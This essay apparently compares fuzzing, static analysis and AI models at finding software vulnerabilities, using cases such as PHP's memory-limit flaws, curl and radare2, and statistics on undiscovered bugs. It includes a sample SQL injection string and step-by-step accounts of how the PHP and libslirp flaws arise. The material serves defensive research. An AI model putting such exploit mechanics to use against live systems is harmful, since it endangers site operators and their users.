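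Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability. Fikar, in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, reports that the new model found about five times as many of these flaws as OpenAI's July model, even though developers had been fixing the kernel in the meantime. The July model had therefore missed many flaws that a better model could find, and the total may likewise be far above 948.

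### Injection: a general rule that tools can check

Kernel bugs usually cause a crash sooner or later, but the common flaws in web software often do not. An injection flaw lets an attacker's data become part of a command. Suppose that a website searches a user's documents by title and builds the database query by joining strings:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM docs WHERE owner = 7 AND title = '" + title + "'"
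```

A visitor enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as the title. The query is now:

```sql
SELECT * FROM docs WHERE owner = 7 AND title = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since `'a'='a'` is always true, the database returns every user's documents. The query is valid and the program runs normally, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes detects nothing.

A taint-tracking tool detects such flaws by marking everything that comes from a visitor as tainted and following it through the program. If the program joins a tainted string to another, the result is also tainted. The tool reports a flaw when tainted text reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a shell command, without passing through a function that makes it safe. Static analysers such as CodeQL can track taint too.

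The tool needs lists of where visitors' data enters, which operations are dangerous and which functions make data safe. It may miss a flaw if the website uses a framework that isn't on those lists. It may also lose track of a malicious title that one page stores in the database and another page uses later. If the website has a homemade filter, the tool must assume either that the filter works, which can make it miss real flaws, or that it doesn't, which can cause false alarms.

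Web scanners test a running site from outside by following links, filling in forms and checking the responses for signs of a flaw. They often submit text that would make the database wait five seconds if the site treated it as a command. If the response arrives five seconds late, the site probably has an injection flaw. A scanner needs no source code, but it can't test a page it doesn't reach, for example because the form before it requires a valid order number, just as a fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches.

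Fuzzers can also check for injection. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, includes detectors that report when its input changes the meaning of a database query or a system command. Almost no program should treat user data as a command, so toolmakers can write that rule once. The remaining limits on finding injection are therefore mostly practical.

### Access control: a different rule for every site

No single access control rule applies to every program. Suppose a customer opens `/invoices/1042`, changes the address to `/invoices/1043`, and sees another customer's invoice. The flaw is a missing ownership check. The request contains no attack string, and a web scanner receives what looks like an ordinary invoice. A taint tracker may detect that the number reaches the database, but the page is supposed to look up invoices by number.

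A tester can catch this with two accounts. The tool records the pages that the first customer visits, then requests the same pages as the second customer. If both get the same invoice, the tool reports a possible flaw. But both customers will also get the same price list, which is public. Somebody has to say which pages are private and who may see them. For a site with 200 pages and five kinds of user, that is

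200 × 5 = 1,000 decisions.

Static analysis can reduce this work by looking for code that departs from a common pattern. If 19 of 20 invoice pages check who owns the invoice, the twentieth is worth inspecting. This method fails if the programmer forgot the check everywhere, or if the check itself is wrong, as in `may_read`.

The weakness matters because these flaws are common. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks the security risks of web applications, put broken access control first in its 2021 list.

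Language models plausibly have an advantage here, since they can infer from the word "invoice" that customers shouldn't see one another's invoices. The macOS helper flaw shows that a model can find such mistakes in heavily used software. But one flaw doesn't give a success rate, and the wrong guesses in the Python study, such as the one about Easter, suggest that models will sometimes report intended behaviour as a flaw. Okta, which sells login and access-management software, reports in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) that its best results came when experts and AI agents taught each other. That would make sense for unwritten rules, although the finding isn't specific to access-control flaws.

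### Cryptographic misuse and timing

Cryptographic code can give the right answer and still reveal a secret. Suppose that a server checks a 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. A guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the bytes one after another, with at most

16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses in place of 256¹⁶.

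This resembles how a compiler helps a fuzzer by splitting one comparison into several, but here the step-by-step feedback goes to an attacker.

A fuzzer will often run code whose timing depends on secret values, but the result is always correct, so an ordinary oracle detects nothing. Some specialised tools measure whether the running time differs between two sets of inputs. Others use a form of taint tracking, marking the secret bytes and reporting any branch or memory address that depends on them. A symbolic executor can look for two secrets that make the program take different paths on the same public input. The user must specify which values are secret, but the rule that timing must not depend on them is the same for every program.

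Cryptographic misuse means applying a sound algorithm in an unsafe way, such as encrypting two messages with the same value when that value should never repeat. Toolmakers can write checks for well-known mistakes. Test vectors, which are inputs with known correct results, catch others, such as accepting invalid signatures. Neither helps with a new protocol whose designers haven't stated what it should guarantee.

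### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws that let attackers run commands on a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of websites use PHP and that researchers found the flaws partly with an OpenAI model. Although PHP is web software, these were memory-safety bugs, not injection or access-control flaws.

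AndrewMohawk (2026), in *Picking apart PHP2Shell*, traces both to what happens when PHP runs into its memory limit. The first, CVE-2026-109618, occurs within one request:

1. PHP is turning form fields into an array. It raises the array's count of finished entries from zero to one before it has filled in the entry.
2. The attacker has sent a very long field name, so PHP's next request for memory exceeds the limit and PHP abandons the operation.
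3. During clean-up, PHP sees a count of one and treats the unfilled entry as a real value.
4. The entry still contains old bytes from a form field that the attacker sent. PHP interprets them as a description of a value and follows it.

The second, CVE-2026-109619, is a use-after-free that spans two requests. A memory-limit error makes PHP skip the line that should clear a pointer. When the first request ends, PHP frees the memory, but the process keeps the pointer. A later request can then put the attacker's data at the same address. Both bugs occur before PHP runs the website's script, so the script can be empty.

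PHP's existing fuzzing could hardly have found either bug. PHP's source code has long included libFuzzer harnesses for parts such as the language parser, JSON, image metadata and `unserialize`, but they pass input directly to those parts and bypass the code that reads an uploaded form. To find the bugs, a harness for that code would also have to make PHP run out of memory at the right moment and, for the second bug, send another request to the same process.

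A fuzzer could do all of this. syzkaller can already make a chosen memory allocation fail during a system call, to test how the kernel recovers. If a PHP request makes 1,000 allocations, a fuzzer could repeat the request 1,000 times and make a different allocation fail each time, which would take two seconds at 500 runs per second. It would still have to find a suitable request, but a dictionary with PHP's bracket syntax for arrays would help.

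Detection would need preparation too. AddressSanitizer doesn't normally detect when PHP has freed part of its per-request memory pool, so the tester would have to switch to the system's allocator while keeping a way to make allocations fail. The first bug reads old bytes inside memory that is still in use, so detecting it would require a sanitizer for uninitialised memory, unless the old bytes happened to cause a crash. With these changes a fuzzer could probably have found both bugs, which makes this a limit of how people use fuzzers. Only a rediscovery experiment could confirm that.

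People had come close to the problem before. Calif, the security company that worked with OpenAI and Wiz to find the flaws, notes in *php2shell* that Stefan Esser discovered a memory-limit vulnerability in PHP in 2004. In 2020 someone reported that long variable names could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. Auditors found the same issue again in 2024, but nobody fixed it because the auditors had not shown that it was exploitable.

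Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. It found critical flaws within days by asking questions based on Esser's old finding. The models used in the earlier audits had evidently missed these flaws too, so much of the credit belongs to people who knew PHP's history. Similarly, in Anthropic's informed trials, a hint about the rule greatly improved the results.

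The same kind of mistake turned up again a month later. Bar (2026), in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed 17 more flaws on November 19, seven of them critical. In one, PHP stops while writing a session file, which stores a visitor's data between requests, and later reads the half-written file as if it were complete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, adds that another patch completes an October fix. A fuzzer that interrupts PHP at many points would be a sensible way to look for more mistakes of this kind.

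### Where fuzzers keep an advantage

Fuzzers do best on shallow memory errors, especially in code that changes often. A working harness can test every new version at little extra cost. At 500 runs per second, one core tests 43 million inputs a day, for about $1 at the assumed price. The successful OpenBSD run cost up to $50, enough to fuzz about two billion inputs at that price.

Fuzzers also have an advantage when a bug results from a combination that nobody had a reason to suspect. Fuzzilli splices JavaScript programs together, and syzkaller puts unrelated system calls into one sequence. An agent that reads code has to choose which interactions to consider, because it can't follow all of them in a large program. The advantage holds only where someone has described the inputs well and a crash reveals the fault. There is also little evidence for it, and the `<legend>` bug in Firefox is a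 counterexample.

Symbolic execution has an advantage over both fuzzing and language models for conditions that depend on exact arithmetic. A model may reach the same answer as a solver by reasoning, as Claude did for OpenBSD, but someone still has to run the program to check it.

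## How to estimate what AI adds to the older tools

Language models have found bugs in most of the classes where fuzzers struggle, but that doesn't tell us how much they add. Suppose that an AI system reports 50 new vulnerabilities in a library that fuzzers have tested for years. People read such a result in three ways:

1. Fuzzers would have found the same bugs with more machine time or a better setup.
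2. The two methods find partly different bugs, so each finds some that the other would miss.
3. No fuzzing that anyone could practically do would have found these bugs.

All three readings can be true of different bugs on the same list. PHP's memory-limit flaws seem to fit the first and the V8 results the second. FFmpeg's slice bug comes close to the third, though a generator that varies the number of slices might find it.

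Researchers could test the first reading by giving the unfixed library to skilled testers who don't know about the bugs, setting a budget in advance, and counting how many of the 50 bugs their fuzzers find. They could test the second by running both methods several times on the same new code. If two model runs share as few bugs as a model run and a fuzzer run do, the low overlap between the methods is weak evidence that they differ in what they can find.

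The third reading is the hardest to establish, because a longer or better run might still succeed. Establishing it requires a well-prepared fuzzer that fails on a budget comparable to the model's, and an explanation of why mutation gets no closer to the bug. Google gave a good explanation for the failure of its 150 CPU-hour run on SQLite, but the run used AFL, which was the wrong fuzzer for SQL.

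### The first-use effect

A new method tends to find bugs in code that older methods have already searched, even if it is no better than they are. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and a fuzzer and a model can each independently find half of them. The fuzzer runs first, and programmers fix the 50 bugs it finds. The model then finds 25 of the remaining 50, all of which the fuzzer missed. If the model had run first, the fuzzer would have found 25 bugs that the model missed.

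Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* plots the vulnerabilities that 21 organisations found over time and shows a huge spike when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. The first-use effect would produce a similar spike with any capable new tool. A tool can clear a backlog like Mozilla's only once, so the rate of new finds after the first pass is better evidence of a lasting advantage.

### Why more machines find few new bugs

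When a new method has its first success, the old one is finding fewer and fewer new bugs for the same effort. Böhme and Falk studied this decline in *Fuzzing* (2020), using more than four CPU-years of AFL and libFuzzer runs on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that finding each additional bug in the same amount of time requires multiplying the number of machines, for example by two. Finding the same bugs in half the time requires only twice as many machines.

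An invented program shows how both can be true. Its first bug appears about once in a million runs, its second once in two million, its third once in four million, and so on. Each doubling of the number of runs brings roughly one more bug within reach:

| Bugs within reach | Runs needed | Time on one core at 500 runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 33 minutes |
| 10 | 512 million | 12 days |
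| 20 | 524 billion | 33 years |

With a second core, the tester could find the same ten bugs in six days instead of 12, or find 11 bugs in the original 12 days. Finding a twelfth in that time would take four cores, and finding 50 beyond the first ten would take 2⁵⁰ cores, or about a quadrillion.

Böhme and Falk simulated larger groups of machines by rescaling the times in recorded runs, so a bug found after 32 minutes counts as found after one minute on 32 machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so real fuzzing should take more machine time. *UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes that, reporting that well-coordinated fuzzers can speed up by a factor greater than the number of machines. Even so, a faster fuzzer would probably still need more and more machine time for each further bug.

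Other evidence fits the pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which code coverage grew roughly logarithmically. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a programmer describes spending a few weeks on a fuzzer for one part of the LLVM compiler. The fuzzer found five bugs, then took longer and longer to find more, and the programmer lost interest.

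Extra fuzzing can still find vulnerabilities, especially if testers choose where to run it. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of allocating additional sessions in continuous fuzzing. The most efficient strategy needed about 92 sessions per vulnerability and the least efficient about 680.

Böhme and Falk's result also applies only while the fuzzer stays the same. A new harness or oracle can make it easy to find bugs that the old setup missed. secret.club's *ring around the regex 1* (2024) makes this point about `regex`, the Rust library for matching text patterns. OSS-Fuzz had potentially fuzzed the library for thousands of CPU-years by then, so the article recommends better inputs and more ways to detect bugs.

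When an AI system finds dozens of bugs in heavily fuzzed code, the same fuzzers probably would not have found them with somewhat more machine time, but better fuzzers might have.

### Second rounds on radare2 and curl

If AI finds many bugs only because language models haven't searched the code before, a second AI search of the same code should find far fewer. radare2, a program for analysing compiled software, offers a rough test. *Myths in R2Land*, by radare2's main developer, pancake (2026), describes years of static analysis and fuzzing with AddressSanitizer on more than a million lines of code. Early in 2026, pancake got access to Daybreak, an OpenAI security system, and fixed all the bugs it found.

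In October, pancake enrolled radare2 in Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, the service that also scans curl. Two weeks later 372 reports arrived, with inputs that reproduced the bugs. pancake could test every report and spotted no false ones.

So the earlier AI round had not found all the bugs that AI could find. Perhaps that round was small, or Anthropic's model was stronger. pancake gives much of the credit to the scanner around the model, which builds radare2 with AddressSanitizer and tests each finding. A new model in a new scanner may therefore have its own first-use effect.

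We can't tell from the 372 reports what fuzzers could have found. Some describe out-of-bounds reads and writes, which a fuzzer with AddressSanitizer can detect if it triggers them. Others describe bugs that would cause no crash, such as one in `rapatch2`, a tool that applies changes to files, where a malicious patch file could run shell commands even with the sandbox on. To divide the 372 among the three readings, we would need a count of each type and a record of which code the fuzzers reached.

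curl has had several rounds. In May 2026, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Mythos found one low-severity bug there, along with several false positives. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The next day he posted that AISLE's system had 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says six of AISLE's finds became catalogued vulnerabilities. Ten weeks later came the 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner, which Stenberg says also listed 23 ordinary bugs.

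Fort founded AISLE and has an interest in this comparison, but Stenberg's posts are public. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) also credits the company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found. Mythos's empty result in August evidently meant that one setup had run out of bugs it could find, as happens with fuzzers. Some of the later finds may also be in new code.

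### The hindsight problem

One way to check whether a fuzzer could have found a bug is to run it on the unfixed program, but the person who sets up the test usually knows what the bug is. Zalewski raised this objection to the Heartbleed experiment.

matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, is unusually frank about this. Another programmer had said that a generic fuzzer failed to find a certain bug in Rust's `regex` library. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or else just b". In the text `zabb`, the library should match the whole text, but it returned only the final `b`.

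matklad wrote a small fuzzer. It found a different bug in that version of the library, then the one matklad was after, and nothing in the latest version. matklad nevertheless calls the argument "very weak", having known exactly which bug to look for and that fuzzers could find it. The other bug is better evidence, since it wasn't the target.

Knowledge of a bug can influence choices that look harmless. Suppose that a fuzzer builds six-character patterns at random. If it uses only the characters `a`, `b`, `.` and `|`, there are

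4⁶ = 4,096 patterns,

and 500 runs per second would cover that many in about eight seconds. With all 95 printable characters there are 95⁶, or about 735 billion, which would take 47 years. Using a small alphabet is sensible when testing pattern matching, so a tester might choose it without knowing the bug. But someone who has seen `.abb|b` is much more likely to choose those four characters. (Other patterns may trigger the same bug, so the real gap could be smaller.)

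A fuzzer's results also depend on its oracle, the check that decides whether output is correct. The programmer whose fuzzer missed the bug had no independent way to tell a correct match from a wrong one. matklad recommends differential testing, which compares the program's output with that of a slow, simple version. Anyone could have done this before the bug was known, but the earlier fuzzer shouldn't get credit for a check it didn't have.

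The second account, *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539* (Marchand, 2026), describes a fuzzer that triggered a serious flaw in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines access to a network. The security company Quarkslab had built the fuzzer to save snapshots of the program's state, so that it could explore long TCP exchanges without starting again each time. Nothing reported the flaw when the fuzzer triggered it, and the fuzzer's developers did not notice.

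A malicious virtual machine can exploit the flaw to make libslirp send back more data than a connection has received. The extra data may include leftovers from other connections, as with Heartbleed. But the read stays inside a 128-kilobyte block that libslirp manages itself. AddressSanitizer treats the whole block as permitted memory, so it doesn't detect the excess read.

Once Marchand knew about the flaw, detecting it was easy. libslirp subtracts 2,048 from 8 in a number that can't be negative, and the result wraps around to

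2³² − 2,040 = 4,294,965,256.

A sanitizer for integer overflow reports this subtraction, but it also reports other overflows in libslirp, so a tester has to work out which ones are intentional. A tester can also mark the unused parts of the block as forbidden, so that AddressSanitizer can detect the read itself.

Bruce Chen and Shi Weiming of the security company STAR Labs, not Quarkslab, discovered the flaw. They reported it to libslirp in May 2026, around the time that Quarkslab's fuzzer was triggering it. The catalogue record from CIRCL (2026) lists them as the finders. NVD's *CVE-2026-9539* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from June 24 and lists STAR Labs as its source.

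A rediscovery experiment with the overflow sanitizer would count this flaw as one that fuzzers can find, but in practice specialists with a purpose-built fuzzer missed it. Both results are accurate, and the baseline depends on whether it includes everything fuzzers can find or only what people have found with them.

Researchers can reduce the hindsight problem by having people who don't know the bugs prepare the fuzzer. They can also set the sanitizers, dictionary and budget before choosing the bugs, test on a large number of bugs, and publish the failures. The same precautions apply to tests of models on known bugs, such as Fort's.

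### Estimating how many bugs remain

The overlap between the bugs that two methods find gives a clue to how many bugs nobody has found yet. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a problem of discovering species, so testers can borrow statistics from ecology. One of ecology's simplest techniques is capture-recapture. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If 40 percent of a later catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about 40 percent of the fish.

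Suppose that a fuzzer finds 40 bugs in a program and a model finds 30, with 12 in common. The fuzzer found 12 of the model's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the bugs, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the two methods found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 bugs, which leaves an estimated 42 undiscovered. The model added 18 bugs to the fuzzer's 40, a gain of 45 percent. The 12 bugs both found are 40 percent of the model's finds, 30 percent of the fuzzer's, and 21 percent of the combined 58, so an overlap percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator.

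The estimate assumes that the methods work independently, meaning that the model is equally likely to find a bug whether or not the fuzzer finds it. Real methods are often correlated. Suppose the program really has 100 bugs, 50 shallow and 50 deep, and the fuzzer finds 35 of the shallow ones and five of the deep ones. The table shows what happens with three models that each find 30 bugs. Within each group of 50, the model's finds are independent of the fuzzer's.

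| The model's finds | Shared with the fuzzer | Bugs the model adds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 shallow, 15 deep | 12 | 18 | 100 |
| 25 shallow, 5 deep | 18 | 12 | 67 |
| 5 shallow, 25 deep | 6 | 24 | 200 |

In the second row, both methods favour shallow bugs. The fuzzer finds 70 percent of these and the model 50 percent, so they share 17 or 18 shallow bugs and at most one deep one. Nearly half of all the bugs remain unfound, but the large overlap makes it look as if few do. In the third row, the methods favour different bugs, and the estimate is twice the true number.

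The bugs that fuzzers and models find could be positively or negatively correlated. Both find shallow memory errors easily, but a model can also detect logic bugs that a fuzzer has no oracle for. If neither can find some bugs, such as violations of an unwritten rule, the estimate can miss them entirely.

Counting mistakes also matter. A false report from one method inflates the estimate because it will rarely match anything from the other. Unmatched duplicates and quick fixes, which can hide overlap on V8, also inflate it. If each system found equally many bugs there, then for every 100 distinct bugs that the two systems found between them, the formula would put the number still unfound at 56 with the 25 percent overlap but only 7 with the 60 percent overlap.

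The small overlap between models in Echo's test is a useful comparison here. Mitchell reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 searched three widely used projects, two in Java and one in JavaScript. Echo cut their 446 findings to the 121 potential issues mentioned earlier. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

The formula can give a rough total for Echo's projects too. Counting each issue once for every model that found it gives

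100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143 finds,

or about 48 per model. An average pair of models shared (20 + 3) / 3, or between seven and eight issues. If the three models found equally many, the estimated total is about 300, so they missed more than half. The models did not in fact find equally many, and some of the potential issues may not be real, so the true total could be well below 300.

Echo's result also weakens one argument for the second reading. Like AFuzz's repeated runs on V8, it shows that the overlap can be small without a deep difference between fuzzing and reading code.

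### Money, labour and false reports

Two methods that find the same bugs can differ greatly in cost. In *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026), a programmer first tried using a language model to find bugs in the compiler for Gleam, a programming language that compiles to either JavaScript or Erlang. The programmer asked the model to read many past bug reports and think of further edge cases. It used about $20 of tokens and found one bug, which Gleam's developers fixed right away.

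The programmer compared this to pulling the lever on a slot machine and decided to write a fuzzer that generates valid Gleam programs, an approach they had avoided because it sounded like a lot of work. The fuzzer can run each program in both languages as a differential test. One trial with one prompt is too little to estimate a price per bug, but $20 is far less than a day's pay for a programmer.

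Much of the cost of fuzzing comes before the first run. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) says that each run takes many hours of preparation, which the organisation is trying to have a language model do instead. If a harness takes ten hours to prepare at an assumed $100 an hour, the preparation costs $1,000. That is $50 per bug if the harness finds 20 bugs, and $1,000 if it finds one.

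With a model, much of the cost comes afterwards, when someone has to check the reports. Suppose that a report costs $10 in model use, that checking it takes two hours at $100 an hour, and that 30 percent of reports are false. The cost per real bug is then

($10 + $200) / 0.7 = $300.

Model use accounts for only about $14 of this total, so even a free model would barely reduce it. Better reports would reduce it more. The 30 percent is the false positive rate Axios reports for Palo Alto Networks, a security company that tried several models on its own products. The rate fell as the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching.

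*VulnLLM-R* (2025) states that fuzzers inherently avoid false positives, but it found that they discovered relatively few vulnerabilities in 24 hours per harness and that identifying the causes still required a lot of work. Fuzzers avoid false positives only if the harness is correct, and PromeFuzz's harnesses often weren't.

Good reports also take time to assess, and false reports are no longer the main problem at curl. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but much too wordy. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, with better ones taking longer. He also receives duplicates because several people run the same tools. About ten reports arrived per day in late October 2026, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). At three hours each, one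 day's reports would take one person almost four working days. curl responded by handling all reports in public except those rated high or critical.

Anthropic has a much larger backlog of unreviewed findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that about 21,000 were awaiting review. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 they had checked, or 91 percent, but Echo, which compiled the figures, warns that those 1,900 were probably not a random sample. If reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the confirmation rate for the rest could be much lower.

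The models' severity ratings have held up less well. Of 27 Mythos findings with CVE numbers, the model rated eight as critical, but outsiders and maintainers later scored only one as critical. In Echo's test, the models rated 45 percent of findings as high or critical, and 26 percent kept such a rating after checking. Weighting a count of findings by the models' own ratings would therefore exaggerate what AI adds.

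Fixing the bugs takes further work. Anthropic's reports to radare2 came with suggested patches, but pancake often had to rework them because they treated the symptom or left similar bugs nearby. pancake's employer set aside a couple of weeks for the work, and pancake fixed about 200 bugs in four days with help from other models. Following up on the reports then expanded the original 372 findings to roughly 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would require a redesign.

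Some of this work may not be worth doing. After filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, Keles (2026) wondered in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* whether cases that billions of people had never run into mattered. The question is fair for ordinary bugs, but less so for vulnerabilities, because attackers choose their inputs.

### What the baseline means for attackers and defenders

If a free fuzzer with an existing harness would reveal a bug within a day, an AI system that finds it adds little to the risk. Both attackers and the software's developers could already have run the fuzzer.

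AI adds more risk when existing fuzzers would have to be improved to find the bug. An expert might need a week to write a generator for H.264 video or a harness that makes PHP run out of memory, and few attackers have both the skill and a reason to choose that target. If a model can find the same bug from a short prompt, many more people can find it, even though a fuzzer could have found it in principle.

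A model also adds something if it finds a bug years before a fuzzer would have. Whoever runs the model first gains those years, which developers can use to protect users and attackers can use to exploit the bug.

Fuzzing has favoured defenders who start early, because new bugs take more and more computing power to find. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding bugs. Google switches to 2.5 million machines, finds five more critical bugs in a month, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

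This protection is weaker against an attacker who uses a different method. Echo's results suggest that an attacker using another model could find bugs the defender's model missed, without outspending the defender. In Echo's test, GLM-5.3 cost about $22, compared with $303 for Mythos, and still found confirmed issues that Mythos missed. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so defenders can run it too, but each additional model gives them more reports to check.

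In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, expects outcomes to vary widely between projects. It guesses that those with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps as much as 95 percent of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Projects that can't afford thorough AI audits, or don't want them, would become extremely vulnerable because attackers can search their code anyway. Others could fix their bugs but couldn't quickly update their users, who would remain exposed.
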